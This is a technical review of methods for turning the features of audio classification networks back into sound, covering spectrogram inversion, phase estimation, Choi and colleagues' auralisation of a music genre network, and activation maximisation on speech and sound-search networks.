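The harmonics of a note lie far apart on a spectrogram, whereas an object in a photograph mostly consists of neighbouring pixels. On Choi and colleagues' grid, the harmonics of a 220 Hz note are about ten rows apart, so a filter three rows high can't cover two of them at once. Similar textures in two parts of a photograph may both be grass, but McLoughlin and colleagues consider a resemblance between a texture below 50 Hz and one above 16,000 Hz unlikely to mean much.

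Sounds are also "transparent", in Wyse's word. A dog in front of a sofa hides the sofa, but two instruments can both have energy in the same spectrogram cell. Their complex STFT values add exactly, but their magnitudes generally do not. If one instrument has a magnitude of 3 and the other 4, the mixture has a magnitude of 7 when their phases agree, 1 when they are opposite and 5 when they are a quarter of a cycle apart. A bright cell may therefore contain more than one sound, and so may a dark cell if the sounds cancel.

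The image network VGG-19 takes colour images with three channels, so to use it on sound, Wyse copied each spectrogram into all three and converted the coloured result back to one channel by its brightness. The visual features combined in interesting ways, but the sounds were much less compelling than the equivalent pictures. In such a network, the gradient for each spectrogram magnitude is the sum of the gradients for its three copies, because changing the magnitude changes all three.

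### What happens to image priors

Activation maximisation on photographs often shifts, scales and rotates the image at random between steps. The ranges Olah and colleagues used for these transformations would drastically affect Choi and colleagues' grid.

| Change | Effect on the sound |
|---|---|
| Shift sideways by 16 cells | The sound moves by 0.37 seconds |
| Shift upwards by 16 cells | Every frequency rises by 344 Hz |
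| Rotation by 5 degrees | A steady note glides by 188 Hz in 2.3 seconds, and a drum hit spreads over half a second |
| Enlargement by 5% about the centre | Harmonics at 220 and 440 Hz move to 93 and 324 Hz |

Of the four changes, only the shift along the time axis leaves the sound itself intact. A pattern that survives all four is more likely to be a broad patch of noise than a note, so gradient ascent with these settings would favour noise. Rotation is the hardest to justify, because diagonal lines in a spectrogram come mainly from gliding pitch, which Choi and colleagues describe as relatively rare in music. Using the time shift alone is a reasonable replacement for all four.

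Blurring and total variation penalise the thin lines of held notes and drum hits. Blurring along time softens drum hits and mostly preserves held notes, while blurring along frequency does the opposite, so the two strengths should be set separately. Some smoothness is still right, because with the common Hann window a pure tone centred on one row also produces half its magnitude in the rows directly above and below. A real spectrogram therefore cannot contain an isolated bright cell. A prior based on the average spectrum of photographs, such as MACO's, would need new averages computed from spectrograms.

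Image priors are easy to reuse unchanged on other signals. *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (2021) applies total variation, random shifts and an L1 penalty (the sum of the absolute values) to a network that takes electrical recordings of the brain as input. Krug and Stober (2018), in *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, used only L1 and L2 (the sum of the squares) penalties on a network that predicts letters from speech. The optimal inputs for the first two layers showed recognisable features, such as energy moving to higher frequencies. Those for the eighth layer and the output did not look like spectrograms.

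Part of the difficulty may come from normalisation. Krug and Stober subtracted the mean from their spectrograms and divided by the standard deviation, so zero stands for an average level. A penalty that pulls values towards zero then favours constant average loudness rather than silence.

### Arrays that belong to no sound

Neighbouring frames share samples, so the columns of a spectrogram are not independent, and some arrays of magnitudes match no signal. For example, a toy STFT with frames of two samples, a step of one sample and no tapering gives two magnitudes for each frame (a, b), |a + b| and |a − b|. Suppose an array for three samples a, b and c contains 4 and 0 in the first column and 0 and 0 in the second. The first column requires a and b to be both 2 or both −2, but the second requires b and c to be 0, so no signal can produce this array.

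A program can still produce a sound from this array. It inverts each column separately, which gives (2, 2) and (0, 0), and averages the results where they overlap, which gives 2, 1, 0. The spectrogram of that signal has 3 and 1 in the first column and 1 and 1 in the second, which should be silent.

AudioLabs' *Signal Reconstruction*, a notebook by Meinard Müller, shows the same effect with a short tone that has a click in the middle. Setting the middle column to zero removes the click from the array, but that column is not zero in the spectrogram of the rebuilt sound, because the frames on either side overlap it. According to the notebook, most modified STFTs have no matching signal. *Explicit consistency constraints for STFT spectrograms and their application to phase reconstruction* (Le Roux, Ono and Sagayama, 2008) derives the conditions that an array of complex numbers must meet to be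 the STFT of a signal, and a measure of how far an array is from meeting them.

Neither deconvolution nor activation maximisation enforces these conditions, so the sound only approximates the array. *Consistent independent low-rank matrix analysis for determined blind source separation* illustrates in a figure how converting an impossible array to sound and back smooths it along both axes. To check a synthesised input, one can compute the spectrogram of the finished sound, run it through the network and compare the unit's activation with the value the ascent reached. If the activation has fallen sharply, the sound is not a good example of what excites the unit. Activation maximisation can avoid the problem by treating the STFT as the first step of the network and changing the waveform itself, since every waveform has a valid spectrogram.

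### Reusing the recording's phase

Deconvolution starts from a real recording, so the missing phases are available. Choi and colleagues multiply each deconvolved value by the complex number e^(jφ), where φ is the recording's phase at the same time and frequency, then apply the inverse STFT. They borrowed the idea from programs that separate the instruments in a recording.

This route is quick and needs no training, but the phases hold information that the network never received, such as the exact timing of clicks within a frame. A listener may therefore recognise the song partly from details that did not affect the network's response. One can test how much the phase contributes by replacing all the deconvolved magnitudes with a constant and listening again, since anything still recognisable comes from the phase.

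According to the slides for *Complex NMF under phase constraints based on signal modeling* (2016), sound quality suffers where sources overlap. For example, if two instruments with amplitudes of 3 and 4 are a quarter of a cycle apart, the phase of the mixture differs from the weaker instrument's by 53 degrees and from the stronger one's by 37 degrees, so reusing the mixture's phase gives both instruments the wrong phase.

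Deconvolution can also produce negative "magnitudes", although a true magnitude is never negative. *auralise.py*, the example code for Choi and colleagues' method, sets negative values to zero after each unpooling step, but not after the final filter. Multiplying a value of −2 by e^(jφ) gives a wave of magnitude 2 with its sign flipped, which puts it half a cycle out of step with the original. The inverse STFT raises no error, and on its own the flipped wave is as loud as one with a value of +2.

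For a first-layer unit, a negative value marks a cell where more energy would have lowered the activation, but when played back it sounds like something the unit responds to. For instance, a filter with weights −1 and +1 along time detects the start of a note. If one row of the spectrogram is 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, the deconvolved row is 0, 0, −4, 4, 0, 0, 0, as in the example with seven pixels. The sound then begins one step, or 23 milliseconds, before the note does. The phase at that step depends on faint background noise, because the recording is nearly silent there. The negative value also flips the wave, which partly cancels the next frame where the two overlap. One can set negative values to zero before playback, or keep them by making separate sound files from the positive and negative parts.

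### Estimating the phase

A synthesised spectrogram has no recording behind it. The usual method for finding phases in this case is the Griffin-Lim algorithm, published in 1984:

1. Give every cell of the target spectrogram a random phase.
2. Apply the inverse STFT to get a waveform.
3. Compute the STFT of that waveform, keep its phases and discard its magnitudes.
4. Combine these phases with the target magnitudes.
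5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the result stops changing, or for a fixed number of rounds.

*From Spikes to Speech* (2025) explains that the method works because overlapping frames contain some of the same information. Converting the spectrogram to a waveform and back does not preserve phases that contradict each other in neighbouring frames. Choi and colleagues' grid, with half overlap, has 257 magnitudes for every 256 new samples, so it contains little of this shared information. A step of a quarter of a frame would give about twice as many magnitudes as new samples.

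The difference between the target magnitudes and the waveform's magnitudes never grows from one round of the algorithm to the next, but it can stop shrinking well above zero. *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* (2012) reports that the algorithm often fails to recover a signal, even when given its true spectrogram and run from several starting points. *Phase reconstruction from amplitude spectrograms based on von-Mises-distribution deep neural network* (2018) reports that the algorithm can add reverberation and "phasiness" to speech.

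Artificial spectrograms are even harder to turn back into sound. *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) notes that for some of them, the algorithm will not produce good audio however many rounds it runs. The toy array is an extreme case. The algorithm stops immediately at either 2, 1, 0 or its mirror image −2, −1, 0, and neither has the target magnitudes.

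An echo in a synthesised sound is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to echoes. Discarding the phases of a real recording and rebuilding it with the same settings shows how much damage the algorithm does to a spectrogram that does belong to a sound. Running the algorithm from several random starts also helps, because differences between the results cannot come from the network.

### Undoing the log and mel steps

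Log compression is easy to reverse for a synthesised input. One undoes any normalisation, using the original mean and standard deviation, and then applies the exponential. *Mel-Spectrogram to Spectrogram* (Meier, 2017), a post on a forum for the audio library librosa, includes code that computes e^x − 1, which reverses log(1 + m), and then runs 500 rounds of phase estimation. But the exponential magnifies errors. For loud cells, an excess of 0.7 in the compressed value doubles the magnitude, so small flaws in the spectrogram can be easy to hear.

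A deconvolved picture should not go through the exponential, because its values are contributions to an activation rather than compressed magnitudes. On a decibel scale that ends at 0, a zero means full volume, so a projection consisting mostly of zeros would turn into loud noise. With log(1 + m), a zero means silence, and the mistake is harder to notice. It is safer to scale the positive part of the picture to between 0 and 1 and multiply the recording's complex STFT by it, as a mask. The mask shows which parts of the recording to keep, but their loudness comes partly from the recording.

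The mel step cannot be reversed exactly. If a band gives equal weight to two frequencies and has a total of 4, the frequencies could have contributed 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or any other pair with that sum. *Signal Reconstruction from Mel-spectrogram Based on Bi-level Consistency of Full-band Magnitude* (Masuyama, Ueno and Ono, 2023) uses frames of 1,024 samples, so the mel step reduces each column from 513 magnitudes to 80. The usual method, which librosa provides, looks for non-negative magnitudes that fit the band totals, one column at a time. It ignores the neighbouring columns, so the result generally matches no signal, which makes the phase estimate worse.

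Masuyama and colleagues estimated magnitudes and phases together instead. They compared the methods on 100 speech recordings using PESQ, an automatic estimate of how listeners would rate the speech quality. Higher scores are better.

| Method | 80 mel bands | 160 mel bands |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitudes first, then Griffin-Lim | 3.31 | 3.82 |
| Magnitudes and phases together | 3.68 | 4.06 |

Doubling the number of bands helped about as much as using the better method, or more. All of these scores are for sound reconstructed from spectrograms of real speech. Synthesised spectrograms may not correspond to any sound, so they will probably give worse results.

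### Trained vocoders

A neural vocoder learns from pairs of spectrograms and waveforms to produce the waveform directly, usually from a mel spectrogram. Some systems combine learning with the older Griffin-Lim algorithm. *GLA-Grad++* (2025), for example, uses it to guide a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into speech in small steps.

The improvement in quality comes from the vocoder's training data. A vocoder trained on speech has learned which phases and fine frequency detail usually accompany a given mel spectrogram, and it adds them even when the array came from optimisation rather than a recorded voice. The result may sound like a person speaking even if the unit responds only to a rough distribution of energy. Generator networks for images raise the same objection, but the vocoder is applied after the ascent and so cannot affect which array the ascent finds. Vocoders designed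 for speech can also make sustained musical notes waver in pitch. The sampling rate, frame length, bands and log formula must match those of the vocoder's training data, or the output will be wrong for reasons unrelated to the network under study.

A feature that appears with both Griffin-Lim and a vocoder is more likely to come from the synthesised array. Feature inversion reconstructs a particular recording, so the recording's phase is available, but using an estimated phase is stricter because the original phase can restore details that the layer had lost.

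| Network input | Method | Route back to sound | What the route adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain magnitudes | Deconvolution | Multiply by the recording's phase and invert | The recording's phase |
| Plain magnitudes | Activation maximisation | Griffin-Lim from several random starts | Estimated phase, sometimes with added reverberation |
| Log magnitudes | Deconvolution | Use the picture as a mask on the recording's STFT | The recording's phase and loudness |
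| Log magnitudes | Activation maximisation | Undo normalisation and log, then Griffin-Lim | Estimated phase and magnified errors in loudness |
| Mel or log-mel | Deconvolution | Spread each band's value over its frequencies, then use as a mask | The recording's phase, loudness and detail within each band |
| Mel or log-mel | Activation maximisation | Undo normalisation and log, then estimate magnitudes and phases together or use a matching vocoder | Estimated phase and detail within each band; with a vocoder, also patterns from its training data |

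## Listening to the features of a music genre network

Auralisation turns a deconvolved spectrogram back into sound, using the phase of the original recording. Choi and colleagues demonstrated it at a music research conference in 2015 and described what they had heard in more detail in 2016. They listened because a spectrogram is harder to read than a photograph, and because the edge detectors that usually form in a first layer remove parts of the spectrogram.

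### The network

The network sorts music into ballad, dance and hip-hop. Choi and colleagues took 8,000 songs from Naver Music, a Korean streaming service, and cut ten four-second clips from each, 80,000 in all. They used 6,600 songs for training, 700 for validation and 700 for testing, so all clips from a song were in the same set.

Each clip enters the network as a grid of 257 frequencies by 173 time steps. It then passes through five convolutional layers, each with 64 filters of size 3 by 3, a ReLU and 2 by 2 max-pooling. The pooling shrinks the grid to 128 by 86, then 64 by 43, 32 by 21, 16 by 10 and 8 by 5. Two fully connected layers then produce the genre scores.

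The network reached 75% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing if the genres were equally common. Some of the errors are probably unavoidable, because each clip has the label of its song, and four seconds of a hip-hop track may contain only a piano introduction. But this is a modest classifier, and a better one might have learned different features.

For the 2015 demonstration, Choi and colleagues also trained a four-layer network, which reached 76% accuracy. Its first-layer filters were much larger, at 12 by 12, so that they would be readable when printed as pictures. The filters looked like white noise before training, but afterwards several showed vertical edges, meaning they respond to sudden changes over time in a spectrogram.

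### From one clip to 320 sounds

To auralise a clip, Choi and colleagues run its magnitudes through the trained network, project each feature map back with a deconvnet, and turn each projection into a sound file using the clip's phases. With five layers of 64 maps each, this produces 320 sounds per clip. In their pseudo-code, they store the output of the forward pass in a variable called "weights" and describe this step as computing the network's weights. Training has already fixed the weights by then, so the variable must hold the switches.

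The released script, *auralise.py*, projects a whole feature map, whereas Zeiler and Fergus kept only one activation. Each sound therefore lasts as long as the clip and includes every place where the feature responded. This suits music, since a listener can follow a feature through a phrase, but it doesn't show which moment activated the feature most strongly.

The script also leaves out the biases, which the forward pass needs but the backward pass doesn't. Suppose the weighted sum at a unit is 2 and its bias is −3. The trained network computes −1, which the ReLU sets to zero, but the script computes 2 and projects it back. In the first layer, this can't change which of several active units has the largest value in a pooling region, because all units in a map have the same bias. In deeper layers, the inputs have changed, so the switches may change too. The effect depends on the size of the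 biases. Anyone reusing the script should add them to the forward pass, especially before reporting that a feature is silent.

A smaller problem arises when all four units in a pooling region are zero. The script then records the first position, which is always the earliest time step and lowest frequency in the region. Any signal passed back to the region from a deeper layer goes to that position, so quiet parts of a clip can acquire a regular pattern unrelated to the music.

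### How much of a clip a unit covers

Choi and colleagues list an "effective" width and height for the filters of each layer. The widths match 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 time steps, so the calculation multiplies three inputs per filter by an input size that doubles after every pooling. It leaves out the extra time steps that each input covers because of the filters and pooling in the layers below.

A unit's full receptive field spans 3 time steps in the first layer and grows with each pooling step and filter after that. Pooling adds the distance between neighbouring units, and a 3 by 3 filter adds twice that distance. The distance is 1 time step in the first layer and doubles with each pooling. The first pooling therefore extends the field from 3 to 4 time steps, and the second layer's filter extends it from 4 to 8. The same calculation gives 18, 38 and 78 time steps for the third, fourth and fifth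 layers, before their own pooling.

Because the frames overlap by half, n time steps cover (n + 1) × 23.2 milliseconds. Choi and colleagues use the same formula for the heights, with the frequency spacing of 21.5 Hz.

| Layer | Published size | Time steps and frequencies in the full field | Full receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 ms × 86 Hz | 3 × 3 | 93 ms × 86 Hz |
| 2 | 162 ms × 151 Hz | 8 × 8 | 209 ms × 194 Hz |
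| 3 | 302 ms × 280 Hz | 18 × 18 | 441 ms × 409 Hz |
| 4 | 580 ms × 538 Hz | 38 × 38 | 906 ms × 840 Hz |
| 5 | 1,137 ms × 1,270 Hz | 78 × 78 | 1,834 ms × 1,701 Hz |

A unit in the fifth layer can respond to about 1.8 seconds of sound, nearly half the clip. The published height of its receptive field, 1,270 Hz, doesn't fit the pattern of the other four layers. Their heights are 4, 7, 13 and 25 times the frequency spacing, so the fifth should be 49 times, or about 1,055 Hz. The published height is 59 times the spacing, so the error may come from a single wrong digit.

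### What the features sounded like

Choi and colleagues auralised four pieces of music: a piano solo by Bach, a song by Lena Park with piano and bass guitar, a song by Toy with drums, piano and bass guitar, and a track by Eminem. They named some of the results, and they say these names are interpretations. The text describes 15 of the 320 feature maps, numbered by layer and position.

| Layer | Feature map | Description |
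|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1-9, 1-27 | Onsets, the starts of sounds |
| 2 | 2-0 | Onsets, more strictly selected |
| 2 | 2-1 | Bass notes |
| 2 | 2-10 | Harmonic parts of notes, without their onsets |
| 2 | 2-48 | Short fragments of melody |
| 3 | 3-1 | Onsets of voices and piano, but hardly of hi-hats and snares |
| 3 | 3-7 | Fundamental frequencies of the top notes |
| 3 | 3-38 | Kick drum |
| 3 | 3-40 | Softened sound, with sudden changes suppressed |
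| 4 | 4-11 | A harmonic texture, without vertical lines |
| 5 | 5-11, 5-15, 5-33 | Textures |
| 5 | 5-56 | Texture of strong percussion together with harmonic sound |

The first-layer descriptions are the best supported because readers can check them against the weights. Choi and colleagues report that filters 1-9 and 1-27 roughly subtract along the time axis and average along the frequency axis. For example, a filter whose three rows are all −1, 0, +1 gives 12 when a drum hit raises all three rows from 0 to 4. It gives 4 when a single note starts in one row and 0 while the note continues, so it responds most to sounds that start at many frequencies at once. In the 2015 demonstration, Choi and colleagues also marked the true onsets in a Bach prelude beside the projection from a first-layer map. They give no score for the match, but readers can check it by eye.

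They suggest that onset detection is stricter in layer 2 because a unit there covers more time and frequency, so it can better suppress sounds that are not onsets, and because it can combine several first-layer detectors.

The descriptions of bass notes and melody overstate what a small filter can detect. A layer-2 unit covers eight rows of the spectrogram, and the network applies the same weights at every height. A note of 440 Hz has its next harmonic at 880 Hz, about 20 rows higher. A unit at 880 Hz therefore gets no input from 440 Hz and can't distinguish a harmonic from a fundamental. The same is true of a layer-3 unit, which covers 18 rows. These features may simply respond most to loud, narrow lines, since the fundamental is often the loudest part of a note. One could test this by playing tones whose second harmonic is louder than the fundamental and checking which of the two remains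 in the projection.

Choi and colleagues say that feature 3-38 extracts the kick drum "with a very good audio quality". Much of that quality probably comes from reusing the phase of the original mixture. While a kick drum sounds, it is often far louder than anything else at its frequencies, so the mixture's phase there is almost the same as the drum's. Any projection that kept those time-frequency cells would give a clean kick drum, whatever the feature had learned about drums. Feature 3-38 does select the right cells, but calling it a kick-drum detector would require testing it on many drum sounds and other low-frequency bursts.

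In layer 4, features respond in fewer places, and their projections are harder to name. Choi and colleagues interpret this to mean that each feature responds to a precise pattern instead of to every edge. They describe layer 5 in terms of "texture", and mainly conclude that deep features capture continuous patterns instead of lines. But the method itself may produce some of this texture. Nie and colleagues suggested that deconvnet pictures look texture-like partly because max-pooling keeps only one unit in each region, and a projection from layer 5 goes through five rounds of unpooling.

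Feature 5-33 was silent for the Eminem track, the only hip-hop among the four pieces, and Choi and colleagues suggest that it may help to recognise hip-hop. However, some features will be silent on only that track by chance. If each of the 64 features in layer 5 were silent on a random tenth of all music, the chance that a given feature was silent only on the Eminem track would be 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 7%, so we would expect four or five such features. Counting how often feature 5-33 is silent on each genre in the 7,000 test clips would show whether its silence is specific to hip-hop.

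The choice of pieces and features also limits the findings. Bach's music belongs to none of the three genres the network learned, and none of the four pieces is described as dance music. Choi and colleagues selected the features they present, whereas Zeiler and Fergus chose theirs at random. Choi and colleagues had already noted in 2015 that not every feature is easy to interpret by listening, so the features they named are probably clearer than most of the others.

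Slizovskaia and colleagues compare the activations of audio networks with hand-crafted features, which are fixed formulas for well-understood properties of sound. For example, an onset detector's activation should rise and fall with a standard measure of onset strength. This comparison is numerical and avoids labelling by ear, but it can find only properties that already have a formula.

### Varying the key, chord and instrument

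Choi and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on their hearing. They made 224 artificial signals, each with one instrument playing chords of one type in one key. They used four keys (E flat 2, B flat 2, A3 and G4) and eight chord types, such as major, minor and diminished. They count seven instruments but list only six: pure sine, strings, acoustic guitar, saxophone, piano and electric guitar. It takes seven to make 224 signals, so the list probably omits one.

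The researchers ran each signal through the network and projected every feature map back, which gave 224 spectrograms per feature. To measure sensitivity to key, they held the chord and instrument fixed and computed the correlation between the spectrograms for each of the six pairs of keys, then averaged the results over all features in a layer. They did the same for chords and instruments. A correlation near 1 means the change made little difference.

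Changing the key had the smallest effect across the whole network, which fits the usual view that key matters little for genre. Changing the chord type or instrument had a large effect in layer 1, where instrument mattered most, and a smaller effect in deeper layers. By layer 5, all three changes gave similar correlations. Choi and colleagues conclude that the high-level features are robust to changes in key, chord and instrument.

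The result for key is odd if Choi and colleagues compared the spectrograms cell by cell, which they imply but do not state. E flat 2 is about 78 Hz and G4 is 392 Hz, so changing the key moves the notes to different rows. The high correlation may then come from something else the signals share, such as the timing of the chords or large areas of silence. They do not report the same correlations for the input spectrograms, which would show how similar the signals were to begin with.

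Correlations can also rise with depth simply because deeper projections are more spread out. For example, the rows 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, each with one bright cell, have a correlation of −0.2. If a projection spreads each bright cell to its two neighbours, the rows become 0, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 0. Their correlation rises to 0.33, even though nothing has become less sensitive to pitch in any useful sense. The test therefore can't separate what the network learned from what the projection does to any input, but repeating it on an untrained network could.

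### Repeating the experiment with random weights

The main control missing from this work is the random-weight test that Adebayo and colleagues ran on image networks. Here, that would mean auralising the same music with an untrained network. If the untrained network's features also sound like onset detectors and kick drums, the descriptions are weak evidence of what the trained network learned.

At least some resemblance is likely. Nie and colleagues found that a deconvnet produces a recognisable image from a random network with max-pooling, and the genre network pools after every layer. Their argument depends on summing over many filters, so it applies best from layer 2 upwards, where each projection passes through all 64 first-layer filters. With only 64 filters, the copy of the input would be rough, but the recording's phase would restore much of the sound.

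Random filters can also behave like crude onset detectors. A 3 by 3 filter tends to respond more to the start of a sound than to its continuation if the weights in its earliest column have a negative sum and those in its latest column have a positive sum. When the weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, each condition holds half the time, so both hold for about a quarter of the filters, or 16 of the 64. The pictures of 12 by 12 filters before and after training are therefore valuable, because they show that the vertical edges were not there at the start. They are the only such comparison in the two papers, and they cover only the first layer.

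The control would be easy to run. One could shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, and repeat this several times. Listeners should then describe the trained and shuffled sounds without knowing which is which. One could also make the same comparison numerically using the 224 signals.

Nobody appears to have published this control for auralisation. The nearest evidence is in Yadav's (2022) master's thesis, *Interpreting Intermediate Feature Representations of Raw-Waveform Deep CNNs by Sonification*, which applies a deconvnet to a network with 11 convolutional layers. The network takes the waveform as input, so the projection is already a sound and needs no borrowed phase. Yadav trained it on AudioSet, about two million ten-second clips from YouTube, and tracked some features during training using a fixed input. At the first saved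 stage, features in the deep layers produced "a full spectrogram". With further training, they became more selective, and some fell silent.

This is roughly what the theory predicts for a network close to random, where the projection lets through sound across the whole range until training removes parts of it. But the network was already partly trained at the first saved stage, and Yadav did not measure whether the full spectrogram was a copy of the input or broadband noise.

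Removing the borrowed phase still leaves some information about the recording. In a waveform network, the switches store positions in time to within a few samples, which is much of what phase describes. Yadav observed that the sounds became significantly worse when strided convolutions replaced max-pooling, which eliminated the switches. Springenberg and colleagues had seen the same with images.

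Other explanation methods for sound have passed versions of the test. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) presents audioLIME, which gives each separated part of a recording, such as the piano, a weight for its influence on the output. A single set of these weights may look reasonable even for an untrained network, so the test used ten randomly initialised networks, each with one snippet from every test song. The explanations behaved randomly, as they should. In *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024), the test followed Adebayo and colleagues in replacing a classifier's weights layer by layer, and the listenable explanations deteriorated. Neither result applies to deconvnet projections, but both show that the test is practical for sound.

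### What else has been played back

Yadav compared supervised training on AudioSet's labels with contrastive training, which used no labels and taught the same network to match two segments from the same recording. With labels, the clearest sounds came from layers 3 to 7 and included a dentist's drill and a buzzing insect, while layers 8 to 11 gave mostly high-frequency noise. Without labels, recognisable sounds continued into the deepest layers, and one feature kept the rap lyrics of a track but removed the music behind them.

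Yadav offers three possible reasons for the noise: the greater distance from the input, the zeros that unpooling inserts, and the supervised features themselves, which may indicate that a sound is present without preserving it. The comparison favours the third reason, because both networks had the same depth and pooling. The vague textures in layer 5 of the genre network may therefore partly result from its training on labels.

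Yadav measured how similar each projection was to its input, using the five frequencies at which the two signals matched best. Similarity fell with depth in both networks, but more slowly in the one trained without labels. This supports what he heard, but similarity is not a sign of a good explanation, because a projection that copied the input would get the highest score.

In another test, he subtracted the projection of a layer's most active feature from the recording and ran the network on the remainder. Recognition became drastically worse, and he concludes that the projections contain sounds needed for recognition. However, he had first scaled every projection to the same peak level as the recording. If a sound has an amplitude of 0.1 in the recording and 1 in the projection, subtracting it leaves −0.9, which is the same sound inverted, with nine times the amplitude. Subtracting any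 other signal at that level might have done similar damage, so the test needs a comparison in which noise or a projection from another clip is subtracted instead.

*A Gray Box Interpretable Visual Debugging Approach for Deep Sequence Learning Model* (Islam, Debnath and colleagues, 2018) presents d-DeVIS, a web tool that plays back feature maps directly. Its network takes logarithmic spectrograms and recognises the spoken digits zero to nine with 95% validation accuracy, using three convolutional layers of 16, 16 and 32 filters. Users can record a word, cut it, play it backwards or change its loudness, then compare the feature maps of the two versions and listen to them through an inverse Fourier transform. The interface labels the altered recordings adversarial, but users make the changes by hand, and no program searches for changes that fool the network.

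Playing a feature map directly needs no deconvnet, so it avoids the problems of the backward pass. But a feature map contains filter responses rather than a spectrogram, and pooling has shrunk it. One 2 by 2 pooling halves the number of frequencies and time steps. Playing the map with frames and steps half as long keeps the pitch right but cuts the sound to a quarter of its original length, so one has to enlarge the map to the original grid or stretch the sound. Islam and colleagues don't explain how they handle this or which phase they use, so it is hard to say what a listener hears.

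An interactive article from the University of Maryland also turns the feature maps of a speech recogniser into sound. It reports that shallow features respond strongly to simple sounds and phonemes, the speech sounds that make up words, while deep features respond to words and parts of words. Shallow layers also keep the speaker's pitch, which deep layers lose. The progression is clearer than in the genre network, perhaps because a speech recogniser has to identify words regardless of who says them, while three musical genres can differ in many ways at once.

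Bicer, Götz and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to a network that recognises acoustic scenes, the kinds of place where a recording was made. They combined guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to produce a coarse map of the regions that matter for a class. They turned the resulting pictures into filters that keep only the parts of the input that contributed to the decision. The filtered audio is real sound from the recording, so it will be recognisable even if the filter keeps the wrong parts.

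Measuring a signal is sometimes more useful than listening to it. Yadav describes how Muckenhirn and colleagues earlier applied guided backpropagation to networks that process speech waveforms. The resulting signals were unintelligible, but spectral analysis showed that a network for identifying speakers used the pitch of the voice, while one for recognising speech sounds used formants, the resonances of the vocal tract.

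A more recent approach is to design the network so that its parts are audible from the start. In *Audible Networks*, Burred and Cella (2025) fit an autoencoder, which compresses its input and rebuilds it, to the spectrogram of a single recording. They set all negative weights to zero after every training step, so the weights of the outer layer act as spectra and the activations give the loudness of each spectrum over time. In a mixture of two trumpet lines and bursts of noise, the three innermost units followed the three sources.

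Burred and Cella also reuse the recording's phase, but they divide the energy of each spectrogram cell among the components in proportion to their sizes. If two components have values of 3 and 1 in a cell of magnitude 8, they receive 6 and 2. The components add up exactly to the original sound, which the 64 projections from a layer of the genre network generally do not, and none can have a negative magnitude. However, the autoencoder learns only to rebuild one recording, so its components show how that recording can be taken apart but not how a classifier would represent it.

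## Synthesising sounds that excite a unit

Auralisation plays back parts of an existing recording, whereas activation maximisation can build a new sound from noise or a blank spectrogram. Any speech or music in that new sound must come from the network, the constraints on the gradient ascent or the conversion to audio.

### Plain ascent on a spectrogram

Hou, Soong and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Improving Singing-voice Detection in Polyphonic Instrumental Music*, used the method without any prior. They trained a network to detect speech in artificial mixtures of speech and instrumental music, then reused its convolutional layers in a network that detects singing in songs. Copying the first layer and training it further gave an F-score of 93.2%, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. Copying only the second layer gave 92.0%, and copying only the third gave 91.7%.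 To find out why, they synthesised the patterns that most strongly activate filters in both networks.

The networks take log-mel spectrograms of 64 bands by 25 frames as input, or about half a second of sound. Gradient ascent starts from a blank input, which can fail in a ReLU network because a unit that outputs zero has no gradient. These networks use gated linear units, which multiply one filter's output by a gate between 0 and 1 that a second filter computes. If both biases are zero, the gate starts at 0.5 and the first gradient is half the first filter's weights, so the ascent can begin.

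The two networks' patterns looked more alike in the first layer than in the second and third, which would explain why the first layer is the most reusable. However, Hou and colleagues compared randomly selected filters by eye, reported no similarity score, and showed the patterns only as pictures.

Zhang, Pardo and Duan (2018), in *Siamese Style Convolutional Neural Networks for Sound Search by Vocal Imitation*, also listened to their results. Their network lets people search for a sound by imitating it with their voice. One stack of convolutional layers, or tower, processes a mel spectrogram of the imitation, and another processes one of a recording. Fully connected layers then estimate how well the two match. The researchers started the ascent from random values and ran it until it converged. They mention no penalty. They used the Griffin-Lim algorithm to estimate the phases.

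| Layer | Imitation tower | Recording tower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low humming | Constant pitches and spikes |
| 2 | More frequencies at once | Fast changes over time |
| 3 | Delicate chirping and flowing water | Modulated sound effects |

Filtered noise can also sound like flowing water, so that description would fit a pattern with little structure. Comparing two versions of the network gives better evidence. In one version, the researchers had first trained the imitation tower to recognise spoken languages and the recording tower to classify environmental sounds. Its patterns were generally sharper and more detailed than those of the version without this training. Both versions have the same layout, so the difference probably comes from the weights, although the figures show only four randomly chosen units per layer.

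A unit in the first fully connected layer receives input from both towers, so gradient ascent has to synthesise two sounds at once. For the units they examined, Zhang and colleagues heard pairs that changed similarly over time but differed in timbre. The synthesised imitation sounded more like an animal and the synthesised recording more like a robot. This suggests that these units compare how the two sounds change over time. One could test this by feeding the network real pairs with matching and mismatched timing.

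To keep the ascent from getting stuck, they replaced every ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.3 instead of setting them to zero. This changes the network under study. If the target unit has a weight of −1 from a unit whose input is −10, that unit outputs 0 in the trained network and contributes nothing. In the leaky version, it outputs −3 and contributes +3, so the ascent can raise the target by making the input even more negative. One should therefore report the activation that the finished spectrogram produces in the original network.

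### Penalties on a speech recogniser

Krug and Stober synthesised inputs for a network that predicts letters from speech, using L1 and L2 penalties, and found recognisable features only in the lower layers. Their settings may explain part of this. The input measures 206 time steps by 128 mel bands, which covers the stretch of speech that affects one predicted letter. It starts with small random values, and the Adam optimiser updates it for 250 steps with a learning rate of 0.05. Both penalties have a weight of 0.001.

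When the gradient for a spectrogram cell keeps its direction, Adam moves the cell by roughly the learning rate at each step, or about 12.5 over 250 steps. Because the spectrograms are normalised, this is 12.5 standard deviations, far beyond what speech usually contains. Penalties with such a small weight may do little to prevent it. A shorter run or a fixed range of values would show whether the unreadable patterns in the higher layers depend on these settings.

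To choose units for activation maximisation, Krug and Stober took a stretch of real speech that the network labelled "a" and picked the unit in each layer that responded most strongly. This avoids optimising an input for a unit that real speech never activates.

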